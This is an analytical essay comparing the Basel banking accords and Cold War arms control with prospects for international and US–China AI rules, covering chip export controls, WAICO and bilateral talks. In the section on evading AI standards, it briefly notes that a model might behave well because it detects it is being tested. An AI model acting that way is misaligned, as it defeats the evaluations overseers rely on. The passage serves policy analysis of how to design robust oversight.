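Trade agreements mainly bind governments, whereas a safety standard for AI would make companies pay for precautions while they compete with foreign companies. The closest economic precedent is the Basel Accord of 1988, in which central bankers from the G10, a group of rich countries, agreed on how much of their lending international banks must fund with their owners' money. Each government wanted safer banks, but also wanted rival countries' banks to bear the same cost.

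### What capital costs a bank

A bank's capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The accord required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets counted for more. A loan to a company counted in full, a home mortgage counted at half its value, and a loan to a rich country's government counted at zero.

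Suppose two banks each have $100 of company loans. The first must hold $8 of capital and borrows the remaining $92 from depositors. The second has a more lenient regulator and holds only $4 of capital. Owners want a return of 15% and depositors want 5%.

| | Bank with 8 of capital | Bank with 4 of capital |
|---|---|---|
| **Yearly return to owners** | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| **Yearly interest to depositors** | 4.6 | 4.8 |
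| **Total cost of funding the loans** | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| **Capital left after losing 5 on loans** | 3 | −1 |

The second bank can lend 0.4 percentage points more cheaply, but a loss of 5 would ruin it. Its cost advantage may be smaller than this, because the safer bank's owners take less risk. If they accepted a 10% return instead of 15%, the two banks would have the same costs. In practice, tax breaks on interest and government guarantees for deposits make borrowed money cheaper, so banks resist higher capital requirements.

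*Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (Kapstein, 1989) describes how a regulator who demands more capital makes domestic banks safer but may cause them to lose business to foreign ones. Trouble at foreign banks can also spread to domestic ones, because banks lend so much to each other. *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons, 2001) reports that claims on other banks averaged about 58% of bank assets in the main reporting countries between 1983 and 1997. Unlike two states choosing a common test protocol, each government has a reason to quietly enforce the rules less strictly on its own banks.

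### From Mexico's debt crisis to the accord

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt, and other countries soon followed. The nine largest American banks had lent Latin America about 1.8 times their combined capital, so they could not have absorbed a general default. The Reagan administration asked Congress for $8.4 billion for the IMF, which was lending to the debtor countries. Many voters saw this as a rescue for the banks. According to an article from the Cato Institute, Congress demanded tighter bank rules in return.

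The resulting law of 1983 required regulators to set minimum capital levels and to encourage other countries to strengthen their banks. American bankers complained that they would lose business to Japanese banks, which held less capital and made over a third of international loans during the 1980s. Simmons traces the American rule to the savings and loan crisis, a wave of failures among American mortgage lenders, rather than to the debt crisis. Those failures probably added to the pressure, but the 1983 law suggests that the debt crisis was the earlier cause.

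Bank supervisors from the G10 had been meeting in Basel, Switzerland, since the mid-1970s without agreeing on a capital rule. In January 1987 the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England published a joint proposal of their own. It defined capital, set risk weights and covered promises to lend as well as existing loans.

The two central banks supervised the world's main financial centres, so they could apply their rule to foreign banks that wanted to expand there, without needing to announce a ban. Simmons, drawing on Kapstein, writes that Japan, Germany and France reportedly accepted the framework because they feared their banks would otherwise fall short of the standards in New York and London.

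Japan won a concession that let its banks count as capital 45% of the unrealized gains on their shares in other companies. Those shares had risen greatly in value. The G10 central bankers adopted the guidelines in December 1987, issued the final accord in July 1988, and gave banks until the end of 1992 to comply.

### A shared solution or a bill for Japan

Kapstein sees the accord as a solution to a shared danger. Banks had outgrown national supervision, and central bankers increasingly agreed that too little capital put the whole system at risk. Britain and the United States then led the way in turning this agreement into a rule.

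Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* that the international rule shifted costs onto foreign banks, especially Japanese ones. American politicians wanted to satisfy voters who were angry with the banks without making those banks less competitive, and an international rule let them do both. On their account, other governments agreed only after the United States used its market power to remove the option of keeping the status quo.

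Such a deal can look voluntary even when it leaves a signatory worse off. Suppose the old arrangement is worth 5 to Japan, the new rule is worth 3, and losing access to New York and London is worth 1. Japan would refuse the rule if it could keep the old arrangement. Once the United States and Britain take that option away, Japan signs because it prefers 3 to 1, but it is still worse off than before the proposal.

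If the accord was meant to hurt Japanese banks, it did not succeed at first. The economist John Wagster found in 1996 that shareholders in Japanese banks had gained around the announcements that led to the accord, which suggests that investors did not expect the rule to hurt them. The concession on shares, which let banks count 45% of their unrealized gains as capital, probably helped, but it later made the rule harsher. A bank with 5 of ordinary capital and 6 of unrealized gains could count 7.7, but only 5.9 if falling share prices cut the gains to 2. Japanese share prices collapsed after 1989, and many banks had to cut back their lending.

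Oatley and Nabors explain the timing better, since years of shared concern had produced no agreement before the joint proposal. But their account does not show that the danger was imaginary, and a rule can protect everyone while placing most of the cost on one country. Singer (2004), in *Capital Rules*, offers an explanation compatible with both accounts. Regulators answer to politicians who may punish them for bank failures or for lost business. When domestic rules can't prevent both, regulators seek an international rule. An American AI regulator under pressure after an accident might similarly want China's companies to face the same tests, whether or not Beijing saw the same danger.

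### When others copy a rule and when they need pressure

Simmons asks why some financial rules spread almost by themselves while others need threats. She starts with a dominant financial centre, chiefly the United States, whose market is large enough to let it set its own rules without waiting for others. The outcome then depends on whether other countries gain by copying the rule and how much their refusal would harm the centre.

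| Do others gain by copying? | Does refusal harm the centre? | What Simmons expects | Her example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Markets spread the rule, and an international body gives technical help | Bank capital |
| No | Yes | The centre applies political pressure, often through an international body | Money laundering |
| Yes | Little | Countries and firms copy the rule with little organized help | Accounting standards |
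| No | Little | Little change without political pressure | Information sharing between securities regulators |

Capital rules spread because banks want others to trust them. Once the G10 had a clear standard, a bank that fell below it looked like a risky partner. Simmons cites a survey by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel supervisors. In that survey, 92% of countries reported using a similar risk-weighted approach by the mid-1990s, including many that had taken no part in the negotiations. She warns that the figures may be exaggerated and that adopting a rule is easier than carrying it out. When Indonesia introduced the 8% minimum after the Asian financial crisis, the estimated cost of rebuilding its banks' capital was nearly 15% of national income.

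A country can profit by refusing to adopt rules against money laundering, because the more countries require banks to report suspicious cash, the more a secretive bank elsewhere can charge. In 1988 Congress threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American payments system if they would not record large cash deposits. The threat achieved little, partly because the Treasury opposed it and officials feared that foreigners would retaliate or build their own payments system.

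Rich countries then set up the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews members' laws, publicly criticizes those that fall short, and warns banks about uncooperative countries. Turkey changed its laws under this pressure. The Seychelles drew strong criticism for a law that promised immunity from prosecution to anyone who invested more than $10 million there. Simmons found that more countries had made money laundering a crime, but that the work was far from complete.

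In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), Daniel Drezner argues that global standards are effective only when the great powers, which he defines by market size, agree on them. If they disagree, they may recruit allies to support rival standards or sign a sham standard that nobody enforces. The 1988 accord fits his claim, because the countries with the most important banks had agreed before others copied it. Simmons explains more fully why small countries followed without being threatened. Under both accounts, powerful states can still agree on a rule that fails to make banks safe.

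### How banks met the rule while risk grew

The original accord treated all company loans alike, so a loan to a failing airline required as much capital as a loan to a profitable food company. A bank could earn more by choosing the riskier borrower without having to hold more capital. It could also sell loans to a separate company it had set up, and promise to lend that company money if investors stopped doing so. If the promise ran for less than a year, the accord required no capital for it. The bank's capital requirement for those loans fell from 8% of their value to nothing, although it would still have to lend to the company in a crisis.

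Supervisors responded in 2004 with Basel II, which used finer risk weights and let large banks estimate some risks with their own models. This made the rule more accurate if the models were good, but it also gave banks more ways to reduce their requirements. In the summer of 2007 the British lender Northern Rock won approval for its models, concluded that it had capital to spare and announced a higher dividend. In September its depositors queued to withdraw their money. The bank's immediate problem was its reliance on short-term borrowing from investors, a risk the capital rule did not cover.

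Basel II can't explain the whole crisis of 2008, since the largest American commercial banks had not yet switched to it. But risk weights caused trouble under both Basel I and Basel II. A bank with $1,000 of highly rated mortgage securities at a 20% risk weight would count them as $200 and need only $16 of capital. A 2% fall in their value would cost it $20, more than the capital it was required to hold against them.

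Basel III, which governments agreed in 2010, raised the requirement for shareholders' money, the most reliable kind of capital, to 7% of risk-weighted assets, including a buffer. It also added rules on short-term funding and required capital of at least 3% of all assets, whatever their supposed risk. The bank with 1,000 of securities would need at least 30 of capital. A 2017 package limited how far banks could use their own models to lower their capital requirements.

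### Uneven adoption and the American retreat

The Basel Committee, the group of supervisors that sets these standards, can review members' rules but can't fine anyone. In 2014 it judged the EU "materially non-compliant" with parts of Basel III, and the EU kept several of its exceptions. China, which joined the committee in 2009, began applying the final Basel III package in 2024, and Japan did the same for its international banks. The EU began applying most of the package in 2025 but repeatedly postponed the part on trading risks, citing delays in other countries. Britain postponed its main starting date to January 2027.

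The United States, which pushed hardest for the first accord, is among the last to finish the current one. American regulators proposed rules in 2023 that would have raised capital requirements by 16% for the affected banks, and a 2024 revision would have raised them by 9% for the largest, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Banks lobbied hard against the increases. In March 2026 the regulators proposed lowering requirements instead.

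Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026) estimates the cut at up to 4.8% for the largest banks if all the proposals pass, while Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) estimates 2.4%. A cut need not break the Basel standard, because the United States had gone beyond it in places. Mondaq describes the new plan as closer to the international text than the 2023 version was.

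On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress that she expected to finish the rules shortly. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that banks still object to holding capital against 10% of the credit that customers could draw but haven't, such as unused credit card limits. Banks now hold none against this credit because they can cancel the limits at any time. Regulators answer that banks might not cancel them in a crisis, the same weakness that the old exemption for short-term promises had. Better Markets, a campaign group, has sued, accusing Bowman of meeting bank heads in secret to shape the rules. Perera (2026) reports in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* that the Federal Reserve wants the case dismissed because the rules are not final.

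This record gives Drezner's claim some support, because when a great power delayed, others delayed too. But China and Japan went ahead, which suggests that a standard can partly survive after its founder loses interest, once banks and supervisors have built their work around it.

### Access and evasion in AI standards

The joint proposal of 1987 worked because Japanese banks had large businesses in New York and London that they could not easily move. An AI standard would need similar leverage, such as customers, chips or data centres that companies would lose by refusing. The United States has all of these, but it already withholds its best chips from China, so it has less left to withhold. Market access is also a weaker tool against open models, which people can download even if the developer has no office or bank account in their country.

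Simmons's question about copying suggests that different AI standards would spread in different ways. A hospital that buys an AI system wants it to be reliable and secure against hackers, so a developer that passes a respected test may win customers, much as a well-capitalized bank does. Few customers would pay extra for a model that refuses to help with biological weapons, since most of the benefit goes to other people, and some would prefer a model with fewer restrictions. A country that hosted developers of less restricted models could profit from other countries' caution, as secretive banking centres do, so rules against misuse would probably need inspections and pressure to spread.

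Companies could also comply with the wording of an AI rule while the danger grew. If a rule required tests for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer could stop at 0.9 × 10²⁶ and improve the model later by other means. If tests applied only before public release, it could keep using an untested model internally. A model might also behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested. Regulators who let developers design their own tests would take the same risk they took when they relied on banks' own models, with far less evidence for checking the results.

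Basel III kept the detailed risk weights and added a crude minimum capital requirement of 3%, which is harder to manipulate. An AI agreement could likewise combine tests of what a model can do with a limit on total compute, so that a developer that fooled the tests would still face the limit. Such a limit would also restrict some harmless models, just as the 3% minimum makes a bank hold capital against even the safest government bonds.

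## Whether the United States or China can lead on AI rules

The first Basel rule spread because the United States and Britain both wanted it and could make foreign banks comply. In AI, only the United States and China have the companies, chips and money to attempt something similar on a large scale. Either could lead by paying for rules, enforcing them or brokering agreement on them. But either government may not want to, and both have so far put more effort into winning the AI race than into regulating it.

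### What each country could use

The United States has most of the world's known AI compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey from the research group Epoch AI, found that about 75% of the capacity it identified was in the United States and 15% was in China. These shares are rough, because the survey covered only 10–20% of the world total and companies have built a great deal since.

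American companies, chiefly Nvidia, also design most of the leading AI chips. Making them depends on ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, so Washington needs the Dutch and Taiwanese governments to cooperate if it is to keep its export controls tight. It licenses some sales to China, including Nvidia's H200 processors, according to the American broadcaster VOA. But InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia considered itself effectively excluded from China's data-centre market by the end of its 2026 financial year.

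China is building substitutes for American chips. In July 2026 Huawei presented a cluster of 8,192 chips designed to run without American semiconductors, according to AI Central's *China Plants The Flag*. Linking many chips can make up for weaker individual ones, but it uses more electricity.

China's models are closer to the frontier than its chips are. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In October 2025 it had estimated that open models from any country trailed the frontier by about three months. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, reported a gap of four to eight months between open and closed models.

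These estimates rely on models that outsiders can test, so they miss models that companies use internally before release. An average across many tests can also hide a larger or smaller gap in one field, such as hacking. The estimates also don't show how many copies of a model each country can run. With five times the compute, the United States could use far more AI agents for research even if the best Chinese model were just as good.

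China can apply a different kind of pressure because it refines most of the world's rare earths. It announced broad export controls on them in October 2025. After Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, the two governments agreed to roll back some trade and technology controls for a year, as Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported. China can therefore make Washington bargain, but it has used this power to protect its own trade rather than to uphold a rule on AI safety.

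### What Washington is willing to do

On 1 September 2026 a White House official said that the United States would ask the G20, a group of large economies, not to create any new bodies to oversee AI. Stan reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) that Washington proposed no rules of its own. Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. The G20 can't compel anyone, so the request mattered mainly as a sign of what Washington wanted.

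On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The US government uses "super intelligence" for all AI, following an executive order mentioned in The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*.) The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but for now no court can enforce it, so an American company could abandon it without a legal penalty. It also places no obligations on foreign companies for now, though other countries might copy the auditors' methods if they were good.

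Trump was blunter at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, where he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anything to control or stifle AI. Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI has "some bad elements" which people must manage very carefully, so he accepts that there is some danger. His words leave room for a deal between two governments with no international body above them, but they make it unlikely that his administration would fund or defend a worldwide regime.

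### Chip controls as coercive leadership

Washington is much more willing to enforce rules that protect its own advantage. For years Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips rented them abroad. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, was a top customer of several American cloud providers. Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and much of it served Chinese firms.

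On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to stop this. It applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Its main requirements are:

- **Large rentals:** suppliers need an American licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides such a company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).
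- **Existing rentals:** data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.
- **Customer checks:** suppliers must find out who the data centre's customers are. If it refuses to answer, the government will presume that they know of a forbidden use.
- **Five countries:** advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they report monthly.

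Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the limit applies across linked data centres and covers customers who train models on behalf of Chinese companies. At the computing speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 750 H100s would take about 16 days to perform 10²⁴ operations and more than four years to perform 10²⁶. A Chinese company that stayed under the limit could still train a modest model, but not one near the frontier.

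The department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could restrict their exports to the United States or blacklist companies. This is how Krasner's enforcer works. The customer checks would also produce records of who uses large amounts of compute abroad, much like the registry Belfield proposes. But China would not have access to those records, which would contain little about what American companies do at home.

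The US government may be less committed than the rule suggests. The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of disagreement within the government. The department had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and it had supported a bill to give it that authority. A court might therefore find that the department has exceeded its authority.

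### Bargaining power or distrust

China's commerce ministry replied on 17 November that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In October the ministry had objected to an American order banning Chinese AI from civilian government agencies, but still asked Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported.

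Supporters of export controls see access to chips as something the United States can later trade for Chinese restraint. This works only if China believes that accepting a rule would restore its access. Suppose American chips are worth 2 units to China and it would lose 1 by following a safety rule. China gains by accepting only if it thinks Washington is more than 50% likely to keep its side of the deal. If Huawei's progress cut the value of American chips to 1.2, China would need to be more than 83% confident. Controls that push China to develop substitutes therefore weaken the American bargaining position, and each unexpected new control makes an American promise harder to believe.

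The November rule does not link access to any Chinese commitment on AI safety. Officials will decide licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so they could loosen the limit as part of a deal. Until they offer to, Beijing has little reason to treat the rule as a first offer in a negotiation.

Nvidia has long argued that controls also weaken the United States. When the Biden administration announced broader controls in January 2025, the company warned that they could squander the country's technological advantage, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). It has since written that its exclusion from China helped competitors build larger networks of customers and developers. Nvidia loses sales under the controls, so its view is not neutral, but the effect it describes is plausible. Unrestricted sales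 wouldn't necessarily be better, since China could use the chips immediately and still build its own.

The controls have not so far ended diplomacy. Trump went to Shenzhen three days after the rule came out, and VOA reports that he and Xi have agreed, though not in writing, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. But analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the chip curbs as one of several tests of a fragile truce, and there is no evidence yet that the controls have led to a concession on safety.

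### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has taken the opposite approach to international bodies. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Xi had promoted at the previous year's APEC summit. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists twelve Asian countries, ten African, four Latin American and three European. The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Malaysia, but no major Western democracy. By November China had ratified the agreement and counted 38 founding members, according to a foreign ministry briefing reported in Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

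The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. Chinese officials say it will concentrate on practical cooperation and on building skills in developing countries. Official accounts mention no power to inspect data centres, test models or punish members.

The day after the signing, China issued an action plan for international cooperation on AI. It covers data, computing power, shared software, industrial uses, training, standards, governance and ethics. Chinese government departments, led by the country's main planning agency, wrote the plan, according to Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026). It is therefore Chinese policy and does not bind WAICO's other members.

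Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and a Chinese weather-prediction system for 30 countries. If all the training places went to WAICO's other founding members, each would get about 27 a year. Open Chinese models probably matter more, because a government can download one, adapt it to local languages and run it on its own computers. It then runs no risk of losing access overnight, as Anthropic's foreign users did in June.

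There are good reasons to doubt WAICO's independence. China proposed it, hosts it and took the lead in ratifying it, and PYMNTS's *29 Nations Join China-Led World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as a step towards institutionalising Beijing's influence over the rules. It is also outside the United Nations system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing, but he too tied WAICO to China, calling it a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had launched in 2023. But Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are large countries with their own interests, and their influence will depend on who funds WAICO, who appoints its staff and how its members vote.

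Xiong (2026), in *When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules*, defends WAICO's priorities by arguing that most of its founding members don't build frontier systems, so they first want the computers, skills and data to use AI at all. This is a fair answer to the complaint that WAICO neglects frontier risk, but it also makes WAICO unlikely to produce a rule on the pace of frontier development. China, which hosts WAICO, is the only member whose companies build models near the frontier, so a strict limit would fall almost entirely on China.

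### How followers decide who leads

Fang and Zhang (2025) argue in *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership* that a country leads by setting rules that others accept, and that being ahead in technology isn't enough. Other countries can buy or copy a product without sharing the maker's aims. Huawei's 5G equipment was good and cheap, yet many governments followed an American campaign to keep it out of their networks. Fang and Zhang consider the EU advanced in AI regulation but not a leader, because few other countries have adopted its model.

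Fang and Zhang, who work at Beijing universities, argue that followers weigh technical needs, economic gains, political ties and security. Some join one side, while others hedge by working with both. Their account of American and Chinese strategy is based on policy documents from 2016 to 2025, which describe what governments hope to do. The paper describes the United States as leading through multilateral cooperation, a description that already looks dated after the G20 request.

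Other countries do follow the United States on supply chains. On 15 November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The signatories belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the materials and chips that AI needs. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reproduces the text, lists five proposed working groups, including one on AI security and resilience. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), from the little-known outlet Bureaucracy Times, reports a proposed fund of $250 million with unclear financing.

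None of these ten countries was among WAICO's first 29 signatories. A day later, Washington's chip rule burdened three of the partners it had just promised to work with. The rule names Singapore as a country with a high risk of diversion and requires licences for the United Arab Emirates unless only preapproved companies are involved. Israeli chip designers without prior approval will face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

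The rule also affects Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, which all helped found WAICO. They want American chips as well as Chinese training and models, the kind of hedging that Fang and Zhang describe. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. American pressure may have contributed, although Malaysia has its own reasons to track how much electricity data centres use. If American pressure did contribute, Washington can get compliance from a country that has joined a Chinese organisation. A government that complies only to keep its chip supply will have less reason to comply once Chinese chips are good enough.

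### Whether an American lead must come first

People who want the United States to secure its lead before it negotiates argue that a country can only be cautious if it has time to spare. American companies that stop for a year to improve safety will lose the lead if China is seven months behind, but not if it is two years behind. A wider gap also gives the leader more time to detect a breakout, as in Gan's model, and leaves the United States in a stronger position if talks fail. Those who think an authoritarian government would misuse advanced AI have a further reason to want the lead secured first. China also may not bargain seriously until it has given up hope of winning.

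The opposing argument is that China understands the purpose of the lead, as its reaction to Amodei's essay suggested, and so has reason to catch up before negotiating. If the United States were two years ahead, it might also lose interest in a limit. And the argument for a lead doesn't specify how big a lead is enough, so negotiations can always be put off for another year.

Timing is the hardest problem for those who want the United States to widen its lead over China before negotiating. Amodei expects a wider lead to create room for negotiation over three to five years, but he also fears a catastrophic swarm of AI agents within six to twelve months. If he is right about the danger, talks can't wait for a wider lead, and the narrow agreements with China in his September plan would have to come very early.

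Outsiders don't know whether China would accept a limit today on any terms. A US lead is valuable protection if it wouldn't, but delay could waste the best chance of a deal if it would. The United States could find out more by keeping its existing controls and stating which safety commitments would lead it to relax them. This would sacrifice little of its lead, but Congress and a later president would have to be likely to honour the offer.

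### Which roles are filled

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider** | Chips and supply-chain cooperation for selected partners | Training, infrastructure and open models for developing countries |
| **Enforcer** | Worldwide chip controls | Has leverage through rare earths, but enforces no AI safety rule |
| **Broker** | Agreements on supply chains among Pax Silica members | Cooperation on development among WAICO members |

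The United States enforces one set of rules, those that keep advanced chips from China. It could enforce safety standards in the same way, for instance by allowing chip sales only to data centres whose customers test their models, but the present administration has shown no wish to. China supplies countries that want to use AI, and some will follow its lead because of what it offers, even if they doubt WAICO's independence. Technical standards could spread through either country's products, but this would more likely lead to two sets of standards than to one.

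No government fills any of the three roles for a rule on the pace of frontier AI. Neither the United States nor China has offered to pay for inspectors, and each would most want them to inspect the other.

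## Agreements between two equal rivals, from the Moscow hotline to the US–China AI talks

During the Cold War, nobody could force the United States or the Soviet Union to keep a promise. They still made several agreements, because each could destroy the other and neither wanted that to happen by accident. The United States and China can also hurt each other badly, so they may be able to bargain over AI without a more powerful state above them.

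### Cooperation between enemies

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin explained why such bargains are possible. They defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits the damage if war comes, or reduces the cost of preparing for it. Two governments can do this by cutting the number of weapons, by exchanging information, or by each holding back as long as the other does, without a written agreement.

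They worried most about a war that neither side wanted. If whoever strikes first can destroy most of the other side's missiles, each government has to act fast on signs of an attack, even though the signs may be false. Having fewer weapons doesn't always help, because hidden ones then matter more. Fifty hidden missiles make little difference when each side has 1,000, but could decide a war when each has 20. A strict cap on AI could have the same weakness, since a small secret project might put a country far ahead of a rival that kept to the cap.

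The two superpowers tried several kinds of agreement over the next decade. All were bilateral except the ban on biological weapons, which was open to all countries.

| | What it required | How each side could check | What it left unlimited | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hotline, 1963** | A direct line between the capitals | Hourly test messages | All weapons | Leaders used it in several crises |
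| **Incidents at Sea, 1972** | Safe behaviour by warships and military aircraft | Crews could see each other | The number of ships and where they sailed | Both navies kept it going through later crises |
| **ABM Treaty, 1972** | At most two sites for shooting down missiles, later one | Satellites and radar | Missiles for attack | It lasted until the US left in 2002 |
| **SALT I, 1972** | A five-year freeze on missile launchers | Satellites and radar | Warheads per missile, and bombers | Both kept the freeze but added thousands of warheads |
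| **Biological weapons ban, 1972** | No biological weapons | No inspections | Research for defence | The Soviet Union broke it in secret |

### Warnings and rules of behaviour

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full. The following June, the two governments agreed to connect their capitals by teleprinter. They chose text over voice because it gave each side time to translate accurately and think before answering.

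The hotline helped during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was entering the war. But leaders could also use the hotline to lie. When President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops.

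American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, pointed guns at each other and sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea agreement banned mock attacks and required ships to stay clear of each other's formations and give warning before dangerous exercises. Naval officers met every year to review complaints, mostly out of public view. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when much other cooperation stopped. But in 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea over the right to sail there, a dispute the agreement had not settled.

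The United States and China have a weaker version of this arrangement. Their officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 to discuss unsafe encounters, and defence officials had met in Washington earlier that month to discuss crisis communication. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) adds that work on a memorandum about preventing accidents has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

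### Limits that satellites could check

The ABM Treaty limited anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming missiles. If the United States could have stopped most Soviet missiles, Moscow would have built more, and Washington would have had to respond. By staying vulnerable, each side gave the other less reason to build more missiles.

SALT I froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and on submarines. It allowed the Soviet Union more launchers, partly because the United States had more bombers and was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile. Neither treaty allowed inspectors on the ground. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and radar, and promised not to interfere with the other's or hide weapons from them. A joint commission handled complaints.

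Satellite images showed missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carried, so the negotiators limited silos rather than warheads. By 1975 the United States had put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles, for a total of 1,650, without breaking the freeze. An AI agreement that only counted chips would leave a similar gap as developers found better ways to use them.

The ABM Treaty also survived a serious violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one deep inside could help direct a missile defence. Moscow claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, but admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. One radar would not have made the Soviet Union safe from attack, and the United States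 had years to object before it could work, whereas a hidden AI project might give a rival only months.

### A ban without inspections

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. The convention allows work on germs for peaceful and defensive purposes, such as vaccines, and has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

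Around the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make drugs and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992.

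Large projects involving many people sometimes stay hidden, so whistleblowers may not expose a secret data centre. Fourteen years passed between the start of the convention and Pasechnik's defection, a delay that also made the threat of punishment too weak to deter cheating. If a government values a payoff one year away at 90% of the same payoff today, it values one 14 years away at about 23%, well below the 50% required in the repeated game described earlier.

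Inspections might not have been enough, because a factory can make vaccines one month and weapons the next. Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose defence and commercial secrets. Governments could raise the same objections to inspections of AI companies.

### From Geneva to the September agreement

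American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, describes the AI talks planned for September as a follow-up to that summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks in New York, alongside tariff negotiations, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That description is consistent with the two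 countries having already discussed AI in Geneva.

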